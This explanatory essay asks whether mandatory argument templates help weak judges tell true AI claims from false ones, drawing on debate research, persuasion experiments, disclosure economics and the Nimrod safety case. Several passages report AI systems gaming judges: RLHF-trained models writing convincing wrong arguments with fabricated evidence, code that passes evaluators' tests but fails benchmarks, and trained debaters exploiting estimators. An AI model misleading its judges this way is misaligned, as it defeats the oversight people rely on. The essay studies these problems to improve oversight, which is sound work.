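# Do mandatory argument templates make AI-generated arguments harder to game?

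## What an argument template is, and how an argument can win without being true

An argument template is a fixed set of parts that every argument must contain before a judge will consider it. The judge, a person or an AI model, reads the arguments and decides which claim to accept. Courts and intelligence agencies already impose similar requirements on people. The proposal is to impose them on AI systems too, in the hope of making it harder to convince a judge of a false claim without making true claims much harder to accept.

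The template requires an argument to give a mechanism, a precedent and its weakest link. Suppose an AI system claims that its patch will stop a payments program from crashing. The mechanism is the process that makes the claim true. In this case, the program crashes when two requests write to the same record at once, and the patch makes the second request wait. The precedent is a past case of the same kind, such as the same change ending the same crash in the refunds program last year. The weakest link is the step most likely to be wrong, which here is the diagnosis, because nobody has reproduced the crash on a test machine and the only evidence is from log files.

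An engineer who reads those three sentences knows where to start checking. But all three could be well written and still useless. The refunds crash might have had a different cause, or the patch might have a worse weakness than the one stated. Gaming a template means meeting its rules in a way that wins acceptance without making the claim more likely to be true. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on this exact template, so the evidence has to come from similar practices and applies only partly.

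### Arguing before a judge who cannot check the work

Developers improve AI models by rewarding good outputs, and for that somebody has to tell the good from the bad. On a mathematics problem with a known answer, a simple program can do it. No such answer exists for a summary of a very long document or a piece of open-ended research. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give both as examples of work where a developer may have to use a second AI model as the judge. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which is training on such a judge's verdicts.)

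That judge will often be a weak judge, meaning one less able at the task than the system whose arguments it reads. A company training its next model may have only its previous model to use as a judge, and human experts also become weak judges once a system surpasses them. Kenton and colleagues deliberately chose a weak judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It could solve about two-thirds of the competition-style problems by itself, and the model in training soon did better. A weak judge can't reliably redo the work, so it has to rely on the stronger system's argument, which is why the form of that argument might matter.

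Experiments mostly use two protocols. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before the judge. Sometimes each defends a different answer, and sometimes one proposes an answer and a critic tries to find fault with it. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent, though the judge can often question it. Consultancy is the usual baseline. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, treat it as a simulation of ordinary supervision by human ratings. Their human judges gained accuracy from debate but not from consultancy. A template could be used with either protocol. If it requires an AI to name the weakest link in its argument, an opponent in debate can point to a weaker one, but in consultancy the AI's choice goes unchallenged unless the judge happens to know better.

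All judges make mistakes, and systematic mistakes are the dangerous kind. If a judge tends to trust long answers, or answers with statistics in them, then rewarding the judge's approval will produce length and statistics whether or not the answers get better. Judge hacking means learning to exploit these systematic errors through training or selection. How far it goes depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection favours arguments that win the judge's approval. A single draft is under very little pressure, picking the best of a dozen drafts adds some, and a long training run adds a great deal. So a template might work well on first drafts but fail under more pressure.

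### Measuring whether the judge is better off

A template can make arguments more persuasive and leave the judge worse off, so persuasiveness is the wrong thing to measure. The useful quantity is discrimination, the rate at which a judge accepts true claims minus the rate at which it accepts false ones:

discrimination = P(accept | true) − P(accept | false)

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge who accepts true and false claims equally often scores 0, and one who accepts false claims more often than true ones scores below 0.

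In an invented example, a judge rules on 100 true claims and 100 false ones. When the AI argues in free prose, the judge accepts 80 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones. The judge is therefore right about 80 true claims and 60 false ones, or 70% of the 200. Now suppose the AI has to use one of two templates.

| Form of argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discrimination | Judge is right |
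|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 70% |
| Template A | 78% | 25% | 53 points | 76.5% |
| Template B | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 65% |

Template A blocks two true claims and fifteen false ones. Template B makes every argument more persuasive and leaves the judge worse off than having no template. A developer who measured only how often true claims got through would pick B.

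With equal numbers of true and false claims, the judge's accuracy is one half plus half the discrimination, so the two measures always rank templates the same way. With an uneven mix, the rankings can differ. If nine claims in ten were true, the judge would be right 78% of the time with free prose, 77.7% with template A and 85% with template B, because the judge says yes more often with B and yes is usually correct. A judge who accepted everything would score 90%. Raw accuracy can therefore make a bad template look good when false claims are rare and perhaps harmful.

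### Persuasion that outruns truth

The worry behind template B would be unfounded if convincing arguments were nearly always correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested this for models that learn from human approval. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In one task, the main model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The judges for the first task were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, who had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. The judges for the second were 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes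 per program and could run their own tests.

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it increased how often people approved wrong answers. On the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built from general user preferences. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues counted only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

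Before training, a model with a wrong answer sometimes began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, its arguments were more coherent, its made-up evidence was more believable, and its remaining fallacies were harder to spot. Errors in its programs also became harder to catch. In one example, the trained model's code passed every test the human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's code. A template that required a coherent argument with evidence would probably have screened out more of the arguments written before training than of those written after.

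In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this experiment. They examined the code and attributed much of the effect to bugs. The reward model scored arguments without seeing the passage, and the model being trained saw only the passage's opening, which was too little to settle the answer in nearly nine cases out of ten. When they reran one of the question-answering set-ups with the full passage, a newer base model and some other changes, accuracy rose above 70% and the hacking disappeared, though they did not repeat the trials with human judges. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long text.

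The critics seem right that the figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The figures are more informative about training in which the judge giving approval can't check the source, which is close to a weak judge's position. The general point also has some separate support. *Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 paper on models' disregard for truth, reports that after training on human feedback, more than 80% of responses earned a perfect rating, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) all became more frequent.

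Outside training, the largest body of evidence comes from politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, and compared their views on a 100-point scale with those of people who had no such conversation. The researchers told the models to use different strategies, such as storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

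Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. With the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar but much smaller effect. When a reward model picked the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies at every turn, open-source models became 2.3 points more persuasive and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. However, the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims without persuading people any better. The persuasive effect came from the number of claims. This is a concern for templates, because a rule that requires a mechanism and a precedent will tend to add claims to bad cases as well as good ones.

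The experiment measured persuasion and the accuracy of supporting claims, not discrimination, because most political positions have no right answer. Its finding that accuracy fell may also be out of date. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reused the facts-and-evidence instruction with a GPT-5.6 model on 60 of the original issues, chosen because people had proved persuadable on them. The model moved opinion by 12.6 points and made nearly three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of its claims were accurate. Newer models may have more factual knowledge. If so, fact-checking an argument's individual claims will catch less than it used to, because an argument for a false conclusion can consist largely of true statements.

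Discrimination is easier to see when the questions have right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered questions on physics, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5 in a free-prose form of consultancy. The model was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the last conversation of the first experiment, which covered the questions students felt least sure about, the model always argued against the student's own answer. It won 76% of the time when its answer was true and 82% when it was false, a difference well within chance. Discrimination was therefore about minus 6 points, and the students' accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Across the four experiments, truth had an advantage only when people started out very confident. The 40 points given to free prose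 in the invented example looks high by comparison.

Putting a rule on the arguments can do better. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories, nearly all of them false, with people who were unsure about them. Without an accuracy rule, the model raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. Adding an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to 4.6 points, while the decrease, at 11.0 points, did not change significantly. This is the pattern of template A. By contrast, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some of their participants a warning that revealed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions. The warning halved the shift in opinion, but nothing in the experiment indicates that it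 protected people from bad arguments more than from good ones.

It is less clear how much of this applies in everyday life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (late 2026) reports a field experiment that found what the title states. But a judge who must give a verdict is more like the laboratory participant, who reads one argument closely and then has to answer, than like a voter, who has many other influences.

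The accuracy instruction worked because the model could tell fairly well which claims were true and mostly did as instructed. A template has to work on systems under pressure to win, and whether it can depends on several disputed questions. One is whether fuller arguments are more likely to be true, so that requiring a mechanism and a precedent stops more false claims than true ones. Another is whether following a required structure improves anyone's judgement or only makes the reasoning look more orderly. It is also disputed whether readers judge better when an argument is split into labelled parts, and whether those parts inform them or mainly persuade them, as extra claims did in the political experiments. Finally, any gain has to survive training, once models learn which mechanisms, precedents and admitted weaknesses a judge likes.

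## The case for requiring set parts

A writer of free prose can choose what to leave out, and readers of a fluent argument may not notice the omission. The case for templates starts from this problem and doesn't assume that AI systems will argue honestly. Supporters also argue that a judge can check separate parts one at a time and combine the results, and that under the right conditions an arguer loses more by hiding a weakness than by admitting it.

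### A missing part becomes visible

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin replaced the logician's premises and conclusion with six parts. Applied to the claim about the payments patch, they look like this:

| Part | What it does | In the argument for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the judge should accept | The patch will stop the payments program from crashing |
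| Grounds | Give the evidence | In the log files, two requests write to the same record just before each crash |
| Warrant | Links the evidence to the claim | Collisions that come just before every crash cause the crashes, so preventing them will prevent the crashes |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | The same change ended the same crash in the refunds program |
| Qualifier | Limits the claim's strength or scope | Almost certainly, at normal levels of traffic |
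| Rebuttal | Says when the claim would fail | Unless something else causes both the collisions and the crashes |

Ordinary prose often leaves out the warrant. An engineer who sees the log files next to the claim will probably connect the two without asking whether the collisions cause the crashes or merely accompany them. Requiring the arguer to write the warrant down makes that assumption visible to the reader. In the template of mechanism, precedent and weakest link, the mechanism largely serves as the warrant, the precedent is one kind of backing, and the weakest link is close to a rebuttal.

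*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts material from a set of documents into Toulmin's parts. A language model can suggest additions, but each one enters the argument only when a person accepts it. In one worked scenario, a researcher asks whether redesigned versions of a cancer drug help patients. The software finds sixteen pieces of evidence in favour and four against, but twelve of the sixteen come from four studies in mice. In the one large trial in people, tumours responded in 27.7% of patients given a redesigned drug with an existing treatment and in 36.0% of those given the existing treatment alone. The case for the drug needs the warrant that what works in these mice will work in patients, which none of the papers states. The software shows this warrant as a separate item, labelled as inferred, so the researcher can question it.

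That scenario illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. The user study consisted of hour-long guided demonstrations for four people: a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. All four recognised the parts from their own work, though they understood them differently. The immunologist could find every part in a typical paper, while the executive took "grounds" to mean a stimulus, such as a conversation or a question. Scholars have had similar trouble, and *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) argues that people who adopted the scheme have often distorted the idea of a warrant. The lawyer pointed out that a ruling's weight depends on which court made it, which the labels don't record. The study measured how well the software seemed to fit professional work, not whether it helped anyone reach truer conclusions or work faster, which is closer to what experiments on argument mapping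 have tried to test.

A judge also has to rate the content of each part, and this may add less than one would hope. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) automated this rating for peer reviews of scientific papers. One language model wrote out the unstated warrant behind each of a reviewer's claims, and another rated its plausibility. On 50 reviews, the resulting score had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings of how well the reviewer had supported the claims, compared with 0.70 for an older score that checked only whether the reviewer gave any evidence. But replacing the plausibility ratings with random numbers typically gave 0.79, and the length of the review alone gave 0.77. On 509 other reviews, the ratings helped more, raising the correlation from 0.19 with random numbers to 0.27, but length alone gave 0.33. The human raters may have been judging partly by length. The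 experiment measured agreement with people's impressions, not whether the reviewers were right.

Toulmin's parts are the same for every argument, so an arguer can prepare for them. In 2008, Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno instead catalogued argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning such as argument from expert opinion, from analogy or from consequences, and attached critical questions to each one. The precedent for the patch is an argument from analogy, so its critical questions include whether the change really ended the crash in the refunds program, whether the two programs differ in a way that matters, and whether the same change failed in a third program that is just as similar. An arguer who must name a weakest link can still choose which doubt to raise, but the type of argument determines the critical questions.

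In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested how well nine models could defend their positions on 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. A judge model identified the argument scheme behind each answer, adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma and put them to the model that had answered. Two judge models then rated whether the claims in each defence were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. They agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed on any of these criteria.

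Every model's failure rate for relevance was below 0.5%. Most failures were about sufficiency. The models differed widely, with 1.0% of GPT-5.4's defences failing at least one criterion, compared with 54.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but used words like "might" and "perhaps" about one and a half times as often. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a model that narrows its claim for a good reason from one that is dodging the question. This is a problem for templates. If the rules require an arguer to admit a weakness and the judge marks down hedged answers, honest arguers will lose marks for following the rules.

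The experiment measured how good a defence looked to other models, because the dilemmas had no right answers. On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model with readable reasoning used one scheme in its reasoning before answering and another in its justification afterwards. A completed template may therefore be a poor record of how the system reached its answer. It can still be useful, because a judge mainly needs to know whether the claim is true.

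### A judge can check the parts and combine them

Suppose the patch will stop the crashes if, and only if, three premises are all true. The diagnosis must be right, the patch must make the second request wait every time, and the waiting must not cause a new kind of crash. An engineer judges the diagnosis 0.6 likely and each of the others 0.9 likely. If the premises are independent, the probability that all three are true is

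0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486

or about 0.49, so the patch is slightly more likely to fail than to work. In prose, the same argument has two nearly certain steps and one probable step, and it reads as strong. A reader who took a rough average of the three would come away with 0.8.

Independence means that learning whether one premise is true doesn't change how likely the others are. This assumption is often doubtful. If the AI has misunderstood how the program works, all three premises could be false, and if it has understood the program well, all three could be true. With no assumption about how the premises are related, the three numbers only show that the probability of all three being true is between 0.4 and 0.6. It is 0.6 if a correct diagnosis guarantees the other two premises. It is 0.4 if the ways of being wrong never overlap, because their probabilities (0.1, 0.1 and 0.4) then add up to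 0.6, leaving 0.4. Evidence from a shared source causes a similar problem. In another scenario from Vink and colleagues, a lawyer removes half of the evidence for a claim about the cause of a mass shooting by setting aside a single inspector general's report.

The engineer can also use the calculation to decide which premise to check first. Reproducing the crash on a test machine might raise the diagnosis from 0.6 to 0.95, which would bring the total to 0.77. Making either of the other premises certain would bring it only to 0.54. This guidance is probably the best reason for requiring an argument to name its weakest link.

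Multiplying, though, means that each extra premise lowers the total, even if it is a sound one. Ten premises at 0.95 each give 0.60, while an arguer who mentions only three of them gets 0.86. A judge who multiplies therefore needs a rule about how finely to divide an argument, or careful arguers will lose to careless ones. The judge must also be able to rate each premise, which isn't possible with obfuscated arguments, where nobody can find the flaw in a long chain.

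Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) automated both the checking and the combining in *ART* (adaptive reasoning trees). In its simplest form, a language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. A judge model rates the strength of each argument separately, then picks the more persuasive one. The system blends these results into a final strength for each argument, and the gap between the two strengths determines how far the claim's score moves. If the supporting argument ends up at 0.7 and the opposing one at 0.4, a claim that started at 0.5 moves three-tenths of the way towards 1, to 0.65. The system labels anything above 0.5 true. The strengths measure how strong each argument seems to the judge, not the probability that its premises are true.

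This experiment measured the system's accuracy on medical claims, general-knowledge claims and common misconceptions, all labelled true or false. It involved no human users. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, averaged 58.6% across the three sets when it answered directly and 69.5% when it reasoned first. With ART, it averaged 70.2% when a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged its arguments and 61.1% when it judged them itself. Across four small models and three sets of claims, ART with self-judging beat plain reasoning in only 4 of 12 comparisons.

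The large judge did better without ART, averaging 79.5% when it answered directly and 74.7% when it used ART on its own arguments. On the general-knowledge claims, half of which were true, its discrimination fell from 62 points to about 52 with ART. So the gain for small models probably came mostly from giving the question to a better judge, which would have done better still by ignoring the arguments. Adding a second layer, with arguments for and against each argument, lowered the large model's score to 59.1%. An older system without the head-to-head comparisons had no similar drop, so the drop may have come from ART's scoring rather than the extra detail.

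These results give little support to the idea that structure alone improves a judge's accuracy. The setting also differs from the problem that templates are meant to solve, because the judge in ART was always at least as strong as the arguer, and nobody had trained the arguers to win.

### Silence can count against the arguer

The most ambitious argument for required parts comes from economics. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if buyers can verify what sellers disclose and treat silence as a bad sign, sellers who know the quality of their goods will disclose it, including most of those whose goods are poor. Economists call this unravelling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the result and how well it holds in practice.

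The same reasoning applies to patches. Suppose five AI systems each offer a patch after testing it on ten recorded crashes. The patches stopped 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 crashes. The judge knows these five results but not which system got which. Any system can show its test log, and the judge can verify it.

1. If no system shows its log, the judge values each patch at the average, which is 6. The system whose patch stopped 10 crashes does better by showing its log.
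2. The four silent systems now average 5, so the one with 8 shows its log.
3. The remaining three average 4, so the one with 6 shows its log.
4. The last two average 3, so the one with 4 shows its log.
5. Only the system with 2 is still silent, and its silence tells the judge what it has.

No rule forced any of these systems to disclose. As Dranove and Jin point out, the result implies that compulsory disclosure is unnecessary wherever its conditions hold. The case for compulsion is that those conditions often fail, particularly because readers aren't suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were too trusting of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A template doesn't rely on the judge's suspicion. If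 the judge refuses to consider any argument with an empty part, an omission automatically gets the worst possible treatment.

The conditions that Dranove and Jin list are about sellers and buyers. Restated for arguments, they are roughly these:

- The judge can verify what the arguer discloses, and disclosing it costs nothing.
- The strength of an argument is a single, well-defined quality, and the judge always prefers more of it.
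- The arguer knows how strong its own argument is.
- The judge knows how strong arguments of this kind tend to be, and draws the right conclusion from silence.
- Different judges want the same thing.
- Competing arguers don't adjust their disclosures in response to each other.

A precedent can come close to meeting the first condition, because the judge can look up whether the refunds program stopped crashing. A mechanism is usually harder to verify. A weakest link is harder still, because a judge may be able to confirm that the stated weakness is real but can rarely rule out a worse one. *Verification Required* (2026), which studies persuasion by AI systems, argues that verification takes resources and many attributes can't be verified at all, and that this undermines unravelling. A template can make an arguer fill in every part, but it creates pressure to do so truthfully only to the extent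 that the judge can check the answers.

Mandatory disclosure can also change what the discloser does beforehand. In Dranove and Jin's example, a drug company that must publish everything it learns about side effects has a reason to run fewer studies of them. They also discuss evidence that public report cards encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. An AI system that must follow a template might similarly learn not to look for weaknesses it would have to report.

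Random checks may make verification practical. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) tests this idea on AI agents that exchange partly verifiable explanations, some of which are audited at random. An agent that gives a false explanation risks exposure, so its explanation is more than cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that take no effort to send and that nobody can reliably check.

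## The case that a fluent arguer can fill in any form

Sceptics argue that even if the payments patch doesn't work, a language model can supply a mechanism, a precedent and a weakest link in a few seconds, and that these will read as well as true ones would. If the judge can't check the entries, the template has only added three paragraphs that don't help the judge tell whether the patch works.

### How much an unverifiable message can tell anyone

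The standard analysis of cheap talk is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something, a receiver has to act on the sender's message, and the two want somewhat different actions. They showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

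Suppose an AI system knows the probability that its patch works, and the judge initially considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The judge wants its trust to match that probability, while the AI aims for trust 10 points higher. If the judge took reported figures at face value, the AI would report 70% for a patch with a 60% chance of working, so the judge would stop believing exact figures. The judge can still rely on two vague messages, "low" for probabilities up to 30% and "high" for anything above that. The judge responds to each with the middle of its range, 15% or 65%. If the patch has a 20% chance of working, the AI aims for 30% trust. Since 15% is closer to that than 65% is, the AI truthfully reports "low".

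With a 1-point gap between what the two sides want, the AI could use up to seven ranges. With a 5-point gap it could use up to three, and with a gap of 25 points or more only one, which gives the judge no information. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* also found that messages in the laboratory became less informative as the players' preferences diverged.

An AI rewarded only for acceptance does best when the judge fully trusts it, whatever the truth is. If some way of wording the weakest link reliably won acceptance, the AI would use it for bad patches as well as good ones, and a judge who understood this would ignore the entry. The unravelling result instead assumes verifiable disclosure, in which, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes, senders can withhold information but can't lie.

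Crawford and Sobel's theory is too pessimistic about some AI systems, because developers also train models to be honest, which brings the models' aims closer to the judge's. It is also too optimistic about judges, because it assumes they know what the AI wants and discount its argument correctly, so the worst outcome is learning nothing. A real judge may believe a well-written entry and end up worse off than with no template.

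### A flaw that neither side can find

Having an opponent attack false entries can fail as a remedy even when the opponent is honest and as capable as the arguer, as *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) explains. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people before human judges, many on physics questions. Debaters could dodge questions in free-form exchanges, so they had each side commit to a set of claims and then argue about one disputed claim at a time. This dealt with the dodging, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

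Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but its factors are so hard to find that encryption has long relied on the difficulty. To argue that the number is prime, a dishonest debater picks a suitable value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one claim is false, but neither can tell which, because knowing would be a step towards factoring the number.

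Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since the honest side could probably convince the judge that factoring is unusually hard. Their physics examples were harder to tell apart from honest arguments. In their general recipe, the arguer starts with an answer to defend, then looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would use. After many repetitions, a false answer is supported by many plausible subclaims, some of them false, and the arguer doesn't need to know which ones.

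Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and that one is enough to sink the conclusion. A critic with time to check five steps, and no clue where to look, finds the false one with probability

5 ÷ 100 = 0.05

or 5%. The judge learns almost nothing from a failed search. If the judge began by thinking it equally likely that all the steps were true or that exactly one was false, five clean checks raise the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to only 51.3%. An even chance of finding the flaw would take 50 checks.

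Requiring the arguer to name the weakest link doesn't help here. An arguer with no idea where the error is can answer honestly and still be wrong 99 times in 100. If the critic used one of the five checks on the named step, the chance of finding the error would still be 5%. The answer might also draw the critic's attention away from the other 99 steps.

Banning long arguments would also block many true claims. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about the same physics questions also became long and depended on many steps. Two of their honest examples had about 30 points each, with less than half of the argument written out. Experts often rely on experience and specialised concepts that they can't reduce to a few steps for a layperson. So requiring a complete mechanism may be hardest on an AI that knows the right answer but can't explain it simply.

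Random checks work better on arguments that don't depend on every step. If a conclusion failed only once 30 of its 100 supporting points were false, five random checks of a failed argument would find at least one false point about 84% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that one can trust arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to hold despite a few errors, but they doubted that such arguments covered many important decisions.

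### Making the arguer find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers the main theoretical reply. In earlier debates of this type, one side split its claim into subclaims and the opponent chose which to attack, so it had to find the flaw. In the new protocol, the opponent has the easier job of estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true.

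1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them.
3. The prover picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn. The estimator's probabilities for the new pieces imply a new probability for the subclaim, which may not match the old one.
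5. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judge settles the last subclaim directly.

The prover's average reward in each round is

weight × direction × (new probability − old probability)

where the direction is +1 if the prover called the old figure too low, −1 if it called it too high and 0 if it accepted it. In the final round, the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, takes the place of the new probability. The estimator gets the same amount with the opposite sign. Suppose the estimator rates the diagnosis of the payments crash at 0.6 and the prover calls this too low. If the estimator's figures for the next set of subclaims imply 0.8, the prover gains 0.2 times the weight. If they imply 0.5, it loses 0.1 times the weight. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest prover who catches the estimator late gains more than it has lost on the way. The prover also gets a small payment at the start, which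 is larger on average when its answer fits the estimator's first probability.

Dividing the 100 steps into ten groups of ten shows how this deals with obfuscation. The estimator can determine that one group contains an error but not which one, so it rates each group 90% likely to be sound. The prover has to pick a group and call 90% too low or too high. If it chooses "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so it averages zero. The estimator can also record that exactly one group is bad, which implies that the conclusion is false. It wins without finding the error because the prover can't find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities.

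The theorem has two halves, and both use a number ρ that measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its parts. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and splits the claim in a stable way, it earns at least

1 ÷ ρ^(d+1)

on average, where d is the depth of the splitting. This holds against any estimator, however powerful. The other half says that for any prover, there is an estimator with only moderately more computing power that limits the prover's average reward to roughly that same amount times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is right half the time can therefore earn only about half as much. Under further assumptions about where training ends up, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly.

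Stability means that small errors in the parts cause only limited errors in the whole. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being flipped, the conclusion flips with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority requires flaws in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to fail if no two errors occur together. When d is 3, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the chain.

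The condition therefore excludes delicate arguments, even correct ones. The protocol rejects false claims, but it also rejects a true claim if the only workable way to split it is unstable. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error, which three of the co-authors found and corrected.

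The result concerns average incentives and doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on each question. It also treats the human judge's final answers as the truth, so it doesn't account for a judge's systematic mistakes. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. The proof doesn't show whether ordinary training would find such an estimator, and Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report that their trained models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or stopped giving useful information.

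Even so, the protocol suggests an improvement to the template. Someone other than the arguer could say how doubtful each part is, and the arguer would then have to show where that assessment was wrong.

### A required argument that became paperwork

Safety engineers have worked with compulsory arguments for decades. In several dangerous industries, British regulators require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021) point out in *Safety Cases* that supporters have justified the practice partly by appealing to Toulmin's theory of argument.

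On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a very hot air duct. A safety case meant to find such dangers had been finished the year before. It had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

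That review, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), was the work of the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator set up after the review, goes through the errors in detail. Four of them concerned the fire directly:

| Entry in the safety case | The aircraft itself |
|---|---|
| Equipment detects and suppresses fires in this part of the aircraft | This part had no such equipment |
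| The hot-air duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews routinely used it throughout flights |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 |

A mechanic could have checked the first entry by looking, and finding the other errors didn't require a search through a hundred obscure steps either. But according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. According to the same manual, the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer's site.

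The people responsible for checking didn't do it either. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards open, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and led its customer to believe the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence's team later classed that hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which turned the exercise into box-ticking.

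The Military Aviation Authority observes that the false entry about fire equipment could also have done harm by discouraging people from thinking harder about fire. Haddon-Cave later called the general result "paper safety" and warned that safety cases had given people a false sense of security. An argument template could similarly reassure a judge who takes a completed form as a sign that somebody has checked the argument.

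Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended keeping them, but making them shorter and involving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft more. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. That December, he noted that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the new approach to safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority still requires safety cases, and its manual adopts the safety researcher Tim Kelly's view that the system depends on having someone with the skill to challenge the argument.

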